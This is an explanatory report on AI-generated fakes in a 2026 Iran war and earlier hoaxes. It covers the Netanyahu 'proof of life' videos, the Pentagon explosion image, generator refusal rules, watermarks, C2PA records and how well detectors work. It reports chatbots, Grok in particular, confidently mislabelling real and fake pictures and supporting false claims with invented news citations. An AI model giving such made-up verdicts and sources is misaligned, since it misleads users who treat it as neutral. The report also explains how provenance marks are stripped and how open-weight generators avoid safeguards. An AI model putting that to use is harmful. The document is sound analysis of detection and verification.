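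The Iranian government could benefit in the same way. In April 2026 Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel commentator, posted an AI image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran as evidence of the killing of protesters that January. The killings did happen, but BBC Verify's Shayan Sardarizadeh debunked the image. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the government could then use the discredited fake to cast doubt on all records of the crackdown, although they do not cite an official who did so.

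Sometimes the forger intends the fake to be found out, because an obvious fake can cast doubt on genuine images. In April 2024 unknown people used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza. The altered image circulated as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. Tal Hagin found the original, in which the man had two legs.

Common advice about spotting AI can also cast suspicion on real people. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because of garbled English on his blanket. Unreadable text is a weakness of image generators, and it exposed several of the fakes from the Iran war, but cheap textiles often have misspelled English on them too.

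AI is only one cause of this distrust. Alimardani and Rigot report that in June 2025 some Iranians assumed their government was exaggerating the deaths from Israeli and American strikes, until they saw the consequences for themselves. Years of false official statements were enough to make them doubt a death toll, without any suspicion of AI-generated images.

### Netanyahu's six fingers

On 12 March 2026 Benjamin Netanyahu gave his first press briefing since the war began. That day an X user posted a screenshot in which Netanyahu's right hand seemed to have six fingers, and asked whether Netanyahu was still alive. The post drew nearly five million views, according to Arab News' *War images and video footage created by AI erode trust* (2026). The full recording shows five fingers on each hand. Sarah Thompson (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand*, attributed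 the apparent sixth finger to a shadow on the side of his palm.

Counting fingers can help identify AI-altered images, such as the AI-sharpened photograph of the American pilot in Kuwait, which shows four on each hand. But a single low-quality frame can also make a normal hand look wrong, and in the case of the video, anyone could have watched the rest of it.

*A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) traces the rumour of Netanyahu's death to 9 March, when people claimed without evidence that an Iranian missile had killed his brother. Two American envoys then cancelled a visit to Israel, and Netanyahu missed a meeting of the military cabinet. An AI video posted on 11 March showed a man resembling him lying on rubble, and on 13 March somebody forged a post saying that his office could not reach him.

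People believed a false account built partly on real events and partly on AI fakes, then rejected the genuine video that contradicted it. Netanyahu posted two more videos to prove he was alive, and doubters found a new flaw in each.

| Video | What doubters pointed to | The likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Press briefing, 12 March | A sixth finger | A shadow on the palm |
| Café visit, 15 March | Coffee that never spilled, a pocket that jumped, a till showing 2024 | Video compression and a cut between shots; the till showed 2026 |
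| Meeting people outdoors, 16 March | A ring that vanished | A dropped frame or compression |

On 17 March he appeared in another video with the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, and the two joked about having five fingers on each hand.

*Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that WITNESS sent the café video to three independent teams of specialists, and none found significant signs of AI manipulation. GetReal, the company Hany Farid co-founded, found none either. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results when they analyzed the videos. The café supplied better evidence when it posted its own pictures of the visit, and Tuquero found that the beams and shelves matched a video of the interior from September 2025.

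A Community Note on X called the outdoor video fake, citing the vanishing ring. The note was wrong, but raters who usually disagree had apparently agreed on it. Requiring agreement across political camps offers little protection against a mistake about video compression, because people in either camp can make it.

The monitoring tool Rolli IQ found the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. That figure measures how much people discussed the rumour, and it may include posts mocking or correcting it. Nobody appears to have surveyed how many people believed it. The people who examined a coffee cup frame by frame were unlikely to be typical viewers, so the episode does not overturn Schiff and colleagues' finding that denying video evidence usually fails, though it does show that a determined group can reject video after video.

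Hagin told Chowdhury that people had started with a conclusion and looked for evidence to fit it. When someone disproved the claim about a sixth finger, they moved on to the next flaw without reconsidering. He recommends asking for evidence in proportion to the claim, with far more needed to show that an official government video is fake than a random TikTok clip. That seems right, though a checker should not treat posting by an official account as proof that a video is real, since governments also post fakes.

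### Why a chatbot's verdict is weak evidence

Many people now ask a chatbot whether a picture is real, and X users can tag Grok under the post itself. On 13 March Grok told one user that Netanyahu's hand clearly had six fingers, which it called "a classic AI artifact", and that its searches had found no matching original. Fact-checkers had already attributed the apparent sixth finger to a shadow.

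Grok then labelled the café video a deepfake. *'Proof-Of-Life' Or Deepfake?* (IBTimes UK, 2026) quotes its reply, which stated that no such event had taken place and that the original post "explicitly calls it advanced unreleased AI". If the post did say this, Grok mistook someone's claim that the video was fake for an admission by its maker. When asked on the same day about the sixth finger, Grok replied that it was probably an optical illusion, according to Northeast Herald (2026).

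Chatbots have also accepted fakes as real. In a test that Full Fact began in February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing a fact-check of it. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as real. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a fake showing a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

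Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly labelled a real video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. It repeated the error after Full Fact had published the correct answer.

Full Fact did not publish the number of questions, so the 39 errors cannot be converted into an error rate. Google objected that the models were out of date and said that its current service debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used a developer channel and had given ChatGPT links to social media posts instead of the pictures. These are fair criticisms of the test, but users can go wrong in similar ways, since someone who pastes a link may not know whether the chatbot examined the picture.

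A chatbot writes a likely answer from its training, the wording of the question and whatever text it can find online. In the first hours of a crisis there may be no reliable text about a new picture, so the chatbot relies mostly on the rumour. Failing to find an original online is weak evidence that a picture is fake, because a genuine new photograph may have no earlier copies. Several models gave the correct answer only after Full Fact had published its fact-check, often citing the article, so they were repeating a human fact-checker's work.

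The weakness goes beyond trouble spotting generated images. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the best models now beat young adults at this task, though not at judging how far to trust their own answers. But those were portraits in a prepared test, and judging a news picture also requires knowing where and when it was taken and what else happened there that day.

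A chatbot can misidentify even an agency photograph with a full caption. Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?* describes how Grok wrongly attributed an AFP picture of a starving child, taken in Gaza in July 2025, to Yemen in 2016. Internet users then accused the French newspaper *Libération*, which had printed the picture, of manipulation. Mistral's chatbot Le Chat also misidentified an AFP photograph, although Mistral trains it partly on AFP articles.

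Correcting the chatbot does not necessarily help. One specialist told AFP that explaining an error changes neither the training data nor the later training that shapes the answers. Grok's problems with war pictures were known well before Netanyahu's briefing. AAP FactCheck's *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (2025) reports that DFRLab had examined more than 100,000 posts on X from the June 2025 war and found that Grok struggled with fact-checking.

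A wrong verdict from a chatbot may do more harm than one from a stranger, because people see machines as neutral. Sam Gregory, the executive director of WITNESS, told Chowdhury that Grok had supported false claims about footage from Iran with invented citations from the *New York Times* and Al Jazeera. Readers who tried to open those citations would find that they didn't exist.

### Extra work for war-crimes investigators

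Sam Dubberley, whose team at Human Rights Watch verifies videos of possible war crimes, told the Reuters Institute that AI fakes have slowed the team down but have not changed how it investigates. Obvious fakes take little time to discard. The bigger problems are the quantity of false material to sort through and public doubt about everything else.

Investigators already had to show where and when a video was recorded. Now they also have to show that AI did not generate or alter it. They may need to prove this years later, because Human Rights Watch and the investigative group Bellingcat preserve material for possible trials. Restrictions on satellite images add further delay, according to Ganguly.

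WITNESS has faced the same pressure. During the war, Alimardani's team received more requests for forensic examination than ever before. Gregory told Chowdhury that human rights groups now have genuine footage checked before anyone challenges it, because they expect opponents to call any damaging evidence AI-generated. These checks take up specialists' time. None of these investigators described a case that failed because of a false claim that evidence was AI-generated, but trials over the 2026 war, if there are any, are probably years away.

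Genuine footage is hardest to verify where filming is most dangerous. During the crackdown of January 2026, contacts in Iran sent WITNESS photographs of blood on a pavement in Shiraz. Each photograph shows only the ground, because raising the phone higher might have given the photographer away. Guards at checkpoints were also searching phones for protest footage. Without a building or a street sign in the frame, an investigator has little to match to a map, and anyone with an image generator could make a similar picture.

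## Have fakes changed what leaders, markets or crowds did?

Fakes have changed a few recorded decisions, most of them small and quickly reversed. There is less evidence that people believed a fake than that they saw it, and less still that they acted on it. Researchers can count views in the hundreds of millions, and experiments give a rough idea of how many viewers a fake might deceive. But to show that a fake changed behavior, an investigator has to identify someone who did something they would not otherwise have done.

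Fakes meant to make crowds or armies act have mostly failed. Ukrainian soldiers did not lay down their arms in 2022 when a fake video showed Zelensky telling them to, and almost nobody answered the calls to free the prisoners in Evin. In both cases, people would have had to take great risks on the basis of a video.

Some people, however, act on a fake without believing it. Network Rail did not have to believe the picture of the broken bridge in Lancaster to stop its trains. Fakes seem most likely to change what people do when waiting for certainty could do more harm than acting on a mistake. Share traders face such situations every day, and military commanders occasionally do.

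### The Pentagon image

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside an office building spread on Twitter (now X) with a claim of an explosion near the Pentagon. There had been no explosion, and PolitiFact noted that the building was not the Pentagon.

Nobody has established who made the picture. The earliest tweet AFP could find came from an account that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory, according to The New Arab. Accounts with blue ticks then repeated it. The tick used to mean that Twitter had confirmed the user's identity, but the company had recently begun selling it. CNN's *'Verified' Twitter accounts share fake image of 'explosion' near Pentagon, causing confusion* (2023) describes one such account, which falsely claimed a connection with Bloomberg News and presented the explosion as an "initial report".

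The Russian state broadcaster RT tweeted the claim of a Pentagon explosion to more than three million followers and later deleted the tweet, according to the Virginia news site Dogwood. Other news outlets outside the United States also picked up the claim, according to the Alva Review-Courier's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market* (2023).

The claim reached investors through accounts they already followed, including @Deltaone, which relays market headlines. It posted the picture at 10:06 a.m., and by 10:10 the stock market had fallen 0.26%, according to The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter*. The account later posted that the picture was fake.

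Estimates of the fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, range from 0.15% in Anadolu Agency's *Fake image of Pentagon blast sparks US stock market panic* (2023) to 0.3% from Dogwood. Some of the gap probably comes from different starting points, since AFP measured its 0.29% from the previous Friday's close. The fall was brief. Anadolu Agency reported that the index was showing a gain again by 10:11, while TRT World wrote that the effect lasted at least ten minutes.

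WSB-TV, an Atlanta television station, reproduced a tweet claiming that the S&P 500 had dropped 30 points and that the fake had caused a "$500 billion market cap swing". The index stood at about 4,190 points that morning, and its companies were worth roughly $35 trillion in total, so a fall of 0.3% was about 13 points, or $100 billion. Reaching $500 billion requires accepting the 30-point drop and counting both the fall and the recovery. Even $100 billion overstates the harm, because only people who sold during the dip lost money, and the buyers gained what the sellers lost.

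The false report probably moved the market. The 0.3% fall came within minutes of the @Deltaone post, and Dumas Clarion reports that the prices of gold and US government bonds briefly rose, as they tend to when investors are frightened. An analyst quoted by TRT World thought trading programs had probably reacted to the fake news. Snopes, a fact-checking site, wrote only that the picture "may have" caused the dip, since a fall of that size can happen on any morning for no clear reason.

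It is harder to say how much of the effect came from the picture. Programs that trade on news mostly read text, and the posts stated the claim in words. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted one sentence saying that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.9%, at least three times the 2023 fall, and recovered within minutes. The post had this effect without a picture because it came from the real account of a trusted news agency. The Pentagon picture may have mattered mainly at an earlier stage, by persuading people to repeat the claim until it reached accounts that traders watched.

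Officials probably did not end the dip either. The Arlington County Fire Department, which covers the Pentagon, denied the explosion just before 10:30, according to PolitiFact. By Anadolu Agency's timing, the index had recovered almost 20 minutes earlier. Many traders had evidently noticed that nobody else was reporting an explosion at such a closely watched building.

### The burning aircraft carrier

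On 1 March 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln with ballistic missiles. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, replied the same day that the missiles "didn't even come close" (quoted in Lead Stories, 2026). Videos of the ship in flames spread anyway, and PolitiFact judged them fake. No witnesses to a hit had come forward, though Robert Farley, who teaches national security at the University of Kentucky, told PolitiFact that people aboard the carrier and nearby vessels would have seen a real one.

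Two weeks later, Coast FM's *Trump fooled by fake AI video*, a Sky News story carried by a British radio station, reported that one of these fakes had deceived the president. The story comes from Trump himself, who told a board meeting on 16 March, in front of reporters, that Iran had shown the carrier on fire and that he had telephoned "the General". A note to the official transcript, the Trump administration's *Remarks During a Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), identifies the general as Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The transcript gives Trump's question as "General, what's with the Abraham Lincoln? It looks like it's burning down." Trump said the general replied that it was not, and that not a bullet had been fired at it. He called the episode "my first glimpse of AI".

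If the anecdote is accurate, Trump took the pictures seriously enough to ask his most senior military officer about them, but that doesn't show he was convinced. He may also have told the story for effect. A day earlier, in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026), he had described the same pictures and said that the ship "was never burning", without mentioning a call or any doubt of his own. The general's supposed answer also conflicts with Central Command's statement that Iran had fired at the ship and missed.

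Nor is it certain that the video was made with AI. Trump named no clip, and Sky News was guessing when it wrote that he had "presumably" seen it on social media. Several fakes fit his description:

- NewsMeter's *Iran attacks US aircraft carrier?* deals with an AI video of a burning ship that had been online since August 2025.
- Full Fact found a still picture made with Google's AI tools.
- Lead Stories checked a video that it thought might come from the game *Arma 3*.

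In Trump's telling, the general said nothing about AI, and it was Trump who attributed the pictures to it.

An NBC News report may explain why a president would need to ask. Three current US officials and a former one told NBC that the military was preparing short videos for Trump of its most successful recent strikes, according to Raw Story's *Trump in 'cocoon of ignorance'*. A president briefed mostly on good news might wonder whether he was missing bad news. A burning carrier was also believable that month, because a fire unrelated to combat had broken out on 12 March in the laundry of another carrier, the USS Gerald R. Ford, according to SeeCheck's *Video Allegedly Showing Fire on a U.S. Aircraft Carrier*.

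The only action in the story is a phone call to someone in a position to know. There is no sign that Trump ordered anything because of the video. The fakes kept circulating long afterwards, and in September Payne (2026) debunked another video of a burning carrier in *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack*.

More troubling, Trump then began calling genuine pictures AI-generated as well. In a 15 March post reproduced by the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, he wrote that Iran's explosive "Kamikaze Boats" did not exist. *Trump calls out Iran for ‘spreading misinformation’ with AI videos* (Ingle, 2026) reports that Reuters had verified footage, filmed from the Iraqi port of Basra, of Iranian boats apparently attacking two fuel tankers and killing at least one crew member. On the day of his post, Trump was asking other countries to send ships to protect tankers in the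 Strait of Hormuz. The US Navy presumably knew the boats were real, so his mistake may not have put any ship at risk, but an ally deciding whether to send a minesweeper had reason to want an accurate account of the threat.

Trump also accused Western media of working with Iran to spread AI fakes, but Reuters reported that he gave no evidence (Cai, 2026). In the same post he suggested treason charges for the outlets involved and welcomed a review of broadcasters' licences by the head of the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator. He had attacked the press in similar terms for a decade, so the fakes gave him a new argument for something he already wanted.

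### When a commander has minutes

The most frightening scenario is that a fake starts or widens a war. The fake could be a false order that seems to come from a commander's superior, false evidence of an attack, or a false threat from an enemy leader. Each would work only if the recipient acted before checking it.

| Fake | What the recipient might do | What makes it less likely to work | Closest real case |
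|---|---|---|---|
| An order to fire or surrender | Obey it | Codes that prove who sent an order; calling back on a known line | The Zelensky deepfake of 2022, which failed |
| An attack on a ship or city | Retaliate | Radar, satellites and contact with the unit said to have been hit | Trump's call about the Abraham Lincoln |
| An enemy leader announcing a strike | Strike first, or answer with a threat | Hotlines, diplomats and intelligence on enemy forces | Pakistan's reply to Israel in 2016 |

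The 2016 case involved no AI. A website published an invented threat by an Israeli minister to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, apparently believed it and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. He had skipped every check his government could have made, but his tweet was not an order to launch weapons. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was fictitious, and nothing further happened.

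False alarms inside military systems test the checks on attack warnings better than wargames do, because players in a wargame know the attack is not real. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air-defence headquarters showed a huge Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a training scenario into a live computer. Fighters took off, but officers compared the warning with satellite and radar data, found no sign of an attack, and stood the forces down within minutes. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he did not think a real attack would begin with only five.

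These warnings came from the military's own instruments, which officers had far more reason to trust than a video on Telegram. The checks still worked because a second source of information did not depend on the first. A forger trying to provoke a nuclear launch with a video would also have to fool the radar.

Codes can confirm who gave an order, but not whether the reason for it was true. An American president orders a nuclear strike by identifying himself with a code from a card he carries, and nobody else has to approve. The code would stop an impostor with a cloned voice, but a genuine president who had been deceived could still order a strike. The only safeguard then would be the president asking somebody first, as Trump says he did.

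The other weak point is that a second picture may not come from an independent source. Wu and colleagues point out that current image tools can keep the same people and objects consistent across many pictures. Google's Nano Banana Pro, for example, accepts up to fourteen reference images. A forger could therefore produce several views of an invented strike that seem to come from different witnesses, and their agreement would prove almost nothing. Some tools can also search the web to get a scene's street signs or weather right. Only something outside the pictures, such as a call to the unit, would count as a second source.

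A militia leader or local commander is probably easier to deceive than the leaders of a nuclear power. He may have no satellites, no secure line and no staff to challenge him, and he can order a reprisal within the hour. Communications blackouts, which were common in the wars described here, make it even harder for him to check a report. A fake would be most convincing during a real attack, when a false report of another strike would fit everything else he was hearing. None of the documented fakes is known to have caused such a reprisal.

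### The threat that did not arrive

Some researchers think worry about political fakes has drawn attention away from worse problems. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) argues that computer scientists spent nearly a decade preparing for fake videos of politicians that would swing elections or destroy trust in video, and that neither happened. Raza found no documented case in which a deepfake video decided the result of the 2024 elections in the United States, India, Indonesia, the United Kingdom or the European Union.

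Raza sorted 438 research papers on deepfake detection, published between 2017 and 2025, by the threat they addressed. Of the 389 that addressed a specific threat, 276 (71%) dealt with faked videos of public figures and 111 with faked audio, nearly all of it recorded in advance. One paper dealt mainly with sexual images made without the subject's consent, and one with fakes passed between people in private messages. None dealt with detecting a fake voice during a live call.

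Harm grew in areas that had received less attention, including sexual abuse and fraud. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, assessed 13 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In South Korea in 2024, sexual deepfakes circulated at more than 500 schools, and more than 80% of the suspects police identified were minors. Also in 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call on which every other participant was fake.

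Raza blames the way research gets published. A new detector is easy to publish if its inventor tests it on the public collections of faked celebrity faces that everyone else uses. Nobody can lawfully share a collection of child abuse images, and police and phone companies hold the recordings of scam calls.

The figures support the paper's general argument, but their exact values are less reliable. Raza assigned papers to categories with keyword rules and did not check a sample by hand, but did resolve ties against the paper's thesis. The harm data also come from places where victims or the public can file a report. No office takes complaints from people misled by a fake missile strike, so a comparison based on reported harm will understate the effects of war fakes, whatever their size.

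Raza accepts that the catastrophe may still come but argues that this possibility cannot justify the present share of research. Raza also disputes the claim that detection research prevented the catastrophe, arguing that journalists and ordinary users exposed most of the fakes in the 2024 elections and that nobody has produced a record of a dangerous fake that a detector suppressed.

The 2026 Iran war is a hard test of Raza's argument, which concerns elections and videos of public figures. The mass of fakes that forecasters had predicted arrived, but most of them showed explosions, ships and ruined streets, not politicians' faces. A detector trained on swapped faces has no face to examine in a picture of a burning ship, so the war gives a further reason to think that researchers prepared for the wrong kind of fake. Raza's own proposals concentrate on phone calls, intimate images and private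 messaging, so they would catch few of the war fakes on public feeds.

The war mostly supports Raza's view. Nobody has documented a strike, a retreat or an uprising that happened because of a fake. Fact-checkers and reporters did most of the exposing, though Google's watermark helped them in many cases. But a fake can do real damage without having "decided an election". The Evin video changed what the BBC and the *New York Times* reported about an attack on a prison, and the dispute over the Minab graves shows that genuine evidence can lose credibility too.

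| Effect | Standing | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A public service or newsroom acts on a fake | Shown | Trains stopped in Lancaster; the Evin video in major news outlets |
| Share prices move | Shown for a false report; unclear for the picture itself | A dip of up to 0.3% on 22 May 2023 |
| A head of government makes enquiries because of a fake | Probable | Trump's own account of his call |
| Leaders dismiss genuine pictures as AI | Shown | Trump on the Iranian boats |
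| A crowd flees or attacks someone because of an AI picture | Plausible | The Yarseli Dam rumour, which apparently had no picture |
| A local commander retaliates for an invented attack | Plausible | None; his checks are weaker than a state's |
| A fake starts a war or a nuclear exchange | Unsupported | False alarms in 1979 and 1983, both caught |

The last three rows could change as more records become public. Governments seldom publish what commanders saw on their phones before giving orders, and the public did not learn of Petrov's decision until the 1990s.

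## Can technical means identify a fake in time?

Software can identify some fakes in seconds, mainly those that still carry a mark from the tool that made them. It does much worse with the rest, and even a reliable mark helps only if somebody checks for it before the fake spreads. Four safeguards can act between the request for a fake and its appearance on social media, roughly in this order: the generator's refusal rules, a watermark, a provenance record and detection software.

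### Refusing the request

If someone makes a fake with a commercial generator that runs on the company's own computers, the company can block the request because of its wording, or examine the finished clip and withhold it. Wu and colleagues note that such services can also restrict accounts and keep logs, which may help trace a fake afterwards.

Refusing the request is the only one of the four safeguards that prevents the fake from being made. But the company has to guess what the user will do with the clip. A film student might type the same prompt, and the video becomes deceptive only when someone posts it with the name of a real hospital.

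Google misjudged this risk when, on 30 July 2026, it added an image generator to the web version of Google Earth, its free atlas of satellite and aerial pictures. Users could zoom in on any place, press "create image" and describe a change. Horowitz (2026), in *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, suggested using it to reconstruct Pompeii for a history class or picture a cabin on an empty lot.

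According to NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026), the open-source researcher Henk van Ess asked Google's AI tool for satellite images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb-cratered hospital in Gaza. "Nothing was refused," he said. NPR's reporters easily made pictures of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and the US Capitol surrounded by floodwater.

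Google withdrew the tool on 31 July, saying that people were sharing screenshots of generated pictures that appeared to break its policies and that it would work on stronger guardrails. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) reports that Google also said in its defence that the pictures carried a watermark and did not appear in Google Earth for other users.

Google had earlier advised anyone unsure about a picture to ask its Gemini app, according to Engadget's *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools it added to Google Earth* (2026). Joseph Cox of 404 Media, who had used the Google Earth tool to put a blast crater in Los Angeles, replied that misinformation does not work that way. His point is supported by the fake satellite picture of the American base in Bahrain, which spread widely despite carrying Google's watermark.

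The withdrawal shows that a company can remove a tool within a day, but removing it may achieve little on its own. Somebody had made the Bahrain picture months earlier without a feature that combined Google Earth and Google's AI, and Jake Godin of Bellingcat told NPR that the new feature streamlined an existing process. The best reason to remove it was probably that it was in Google Earth, which investigators use to check whether other pictures are real. The examples that raised the alarm came largely from journalists and researchers testing the tool, so it is not known whether the withdrawal prevented a hoax.

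### A mark in the pixels

If the company accepts the engagement farmer's request, its software may mark the video while generating it. Google's hidden watermark, SynthID, exposed many of the fakes in the Iran war. It changes the pixels in a way that people cannot see but a matching detector can recognise.

A simplified version shows how this is possible. Suppose the software shifts the brightness of every pixel by one step out of 256, up or down, according to a secret pattern. To check a picture, the detector calculates:

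score = average over all pixels of (pattern × difference from the picture's average brightness)

The pattern is +1 where the software brightened a pixel and −1 where it darkened one. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative products nearly cancel. For a picture with a million pixels whose brightness typically varies by 50 steps, the score will usually be within about 0.05 of zero. The marked picture's score is about 1, or 20 times that scatter. If only a tenth of the picture survived, its score would still be about six times its own scatter, provided that the detector could determine which part of the pattern that piece contained. SynthID also spreads a faint signal over the whole picture, but it uses trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern.

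A watermark match is therefore strong evidence that a particular kind of tool produced or edited the file. The event shown may still be real, as with the AI-enhanced image of the American pilot in Kuwait. A missing watermark proves much less. The picture may have come from a camera or from a generator that adds no watermark, or someone may have removed the watermark, or heavy processing may have damaged it.

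### A record attached to the file

The generator may also attach a provenance record, usually in the C2PA format, which is named after the industry coalition that developed it. The process has four steps:

1. The tool writes a statement of how it made or edited the file.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content.
3. It signs the statement and the hash with a secret key, and a certificate identifies the key's owner.
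4. Checking software recalculates the hash and verifies the signature.

Unlike a watermark that only marks AI output, this system can also help show that a genuine picture is real, because a camera can sign what it records. A signed picture could have helped in the dispute over the children's graves at Minab. But Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS told the Reuters Institute that most phones do not sign pictures, most AI models do not attach records and most platforms do not show them. She concluded that in the Iran war provenance "isn't yet a factor".

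The record is also easy to lose by accident, because it is attached to the picture rather than part of it. A screenshot is a new file with no record, and platforms often discard the record when they compress an upload.

| Signal | What it shows if present | What it shows if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | A tool that uses this watermark made or edited the picture | Little; the tool may use no watermark, or the mark may be lost |
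| Valid C2PA record from an AI tool | The named tool handled the file | Little; a screenshot or upload may have removed it |
| Valid C2PA record from a camera | The named device signed the file, though the caption may be false | Almost nothing; most phones do not sign pictures |
| AI label on a platform | The uploader or the platform classed the post as AI | Little; platforms miss many |

### What survives the upload

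In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to machine-readable AI marks when a file is posted to social media. On 21 September 2026 they asked ten popular tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools produced only one of the two, so they obtained 17 files, of which 15 contained a mark showing the file was AI-generated. They uploaded the files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and checked for labels 24 hours later.

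| Tool | Machine-readable marks | Visible mark | Uploads that platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Metadata, C2PA, SynthID | Yes | 7 of 7 |
| Grok | Metadata, C2PA | No | 6 of 7 |
| CapCut | Metadata, C2PA | Yes | 5 of 7 |
| OpenAI | Metadata, C2PA, SynthID | No | 4 of 7 |
| Adobe | Metadata, C2PA | No | 4 of 7 |
| Runway | Metadata, C2PA, SynthID | No | 2 of 3 |
| HappyHorse | Metadata | Yes | 3 of 4 |
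| Meta AI | Metadata | No | 2 of 3 |
| Luma | None | Yes | 2 of 7 |
| Kling AI | Metadata | Yes | 1 of 7 |

Metadata here means ordinary descriptive fields in the file, which are unsigned, unlike C2PA records. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). Instagram labelled 14 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17 and X 7 of 17. The platforms labelled 74% of files from the six tools that attach C2PA records and 38% of files from the other four, which suggests that the records help.

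But platforms did not always label files that had a record. TikTok says it reads C2PA, yet it labelled neither OpenAI file. YouTube did not label OpenAI's video either, but it did label Luma's, which had only a visible mark. A detection system that YouTube introduced in May 2026 may have applied that label. YouTube lets creators remove this system's labels, but not those based on more reliable signals, which is sensible because detectors can make mistakes.

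Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts again where they could. The platforms had apparently removed most of the original marks, except mainly those that OpenAI's and Google's own checkers could read. TikTok consistently added its own signals to the files it had labelled. A video saved from one platform and posted on another may therefore carry fewer marks for the second platform to detect.

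The experiment was small and used a single account, and the researchers made no effort to hide that the files were AI-generated. It also does not show how quickly the labels appeared. A label that arrives within a day may still be too late for millions of viewers, as the note on the fake video of the Burj Khalifa collapsing was.

Labels are rarer on posts that other people make. In August 2026, the same researchers collected 10,722 posts by searching for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", along with some AI-related terms, and examined 500 by hand. They applied the EU's definition of a deepfake, which covers realistic invented places and events as well as people. Among the posts found without the AI-related terms, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which platforms had labelled 14. The deepfakes included fabricated war footage, and their median view count, where known, was 160,000.

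The 33% figure comes from a small sample that probably excludes the most convincing fakes, because the researchers counted a post as AI only if they could see clear signs of it. Some of the missed fakes may have carried labels, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

### Fakes that never had a mark

So far the engagement farmer has used a tool whose owner cooperates. A state operator, or a hobbyist with a good computer, can avoid refusals, logs and account closures by running an open-weight generator, which its developer has published for anyone to download. Wu and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 as open-weight. It can edit parts of a picture and accept up to ten reference images.

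Google could end its Google Earth experiment overnight because every request went through its computers. A developer can stop distributing an open-weight model, but people who have downloaded copies can keep using them. The developer can build in a watermark but cannot ensure that every copy keeps applying it.

Fakes from such models, like fakes that have lost their marks, leave a checker nothing in the file to verify. The remaining option is software that judges the picture itself.

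### How well detectors work

A specialised detector is a program trained on many examples to recognise statistical traces that generators leave in pictures. General AI models that accept images, including those behind chatbots, can also judge whether a scene makes sense. Chrysidis and colleagues tested three programs of each kind on 10,866 images from X that they had classed as AI-generated and an equal number that were genuine but miscaptioned. All the images were from 2023 to 2025, and no program received extra training for the test.

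OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had the best overall accuracy, at 69.9%, and the best specialised detector, BFree, reached 62.4%. Guessing would have given 50%. Every program caught a smaller share of newer fakes than of older ones. The specialised detector RINE caught 75% of fakes from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025, and Google's Gemma 3 fell from 82% to 62%. The rate of false alarms on genuine pictures hardly changed, so detection got worse because newer fakes look more like photographs.

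The two kinds of program made different mistakes. All three specialised detectors missed a fake picture of a pope holding a rainbow flag, which the general models caught, perhaps because the scene was implausible. The reverse happened with a fake picture of Joe Biden. Using both kinds together might therefore help, though agreement between them would not prove anything on its own.

Half of the test images were fake. When fakes are rarer, false alarms can outnumber correct ones for software just as they do for human viewers. Suppose that a platform or newsroom receives 10,000 clips during a crisis and 5% of them are AI-generated. That makes 500 fakes and 9,500 genuine clips. GPT-5-mini caught 55% of the fakes in the test and wrongly flagged 15.06% of the genuine pictures. If it did equally well on the clips, the results would be:

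- fakes that it catches: 500 × 0.55 = 275
- genuine clips that it wrongly flags: 9,500 × 0.1506 ≈ 1,431
- share of flagged clips that are fake: 275 ÷ (275 + 1,431) ≈ 16%

About five of every six flagged clips would be genuine. The other programs would do worse:

| Program | Fakes caught, of 500 | Genuine clips wrongly flagged, of 9,500 | Share of flagged clips that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 275 | 1,431 | 16% |
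| Grok 4.1 Fast | 261 | 2,010 | 12% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 351 | 2,945 | 11% |
| BFree | 264 | 2,642 | 9% |
| RINE | 264 | 2,901 | 8% |
| SPAI | 207 | 2,343 | 8% |

Automatic removal on this basis would delete far more evidence than propaganda. At five minutes per clip, human review of the 1,706 clips that GPT-5-mini flagged would take about 142 hours. The model's false alarm rate would have to fall to about 3% for half of the flagged clips to be fake.

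The same program may help an investigator who already doubts a picture much more than it helps a platform that scans everything. If half of the 10,000 clips were fake, nearly four in five of those it flagged would be fake.

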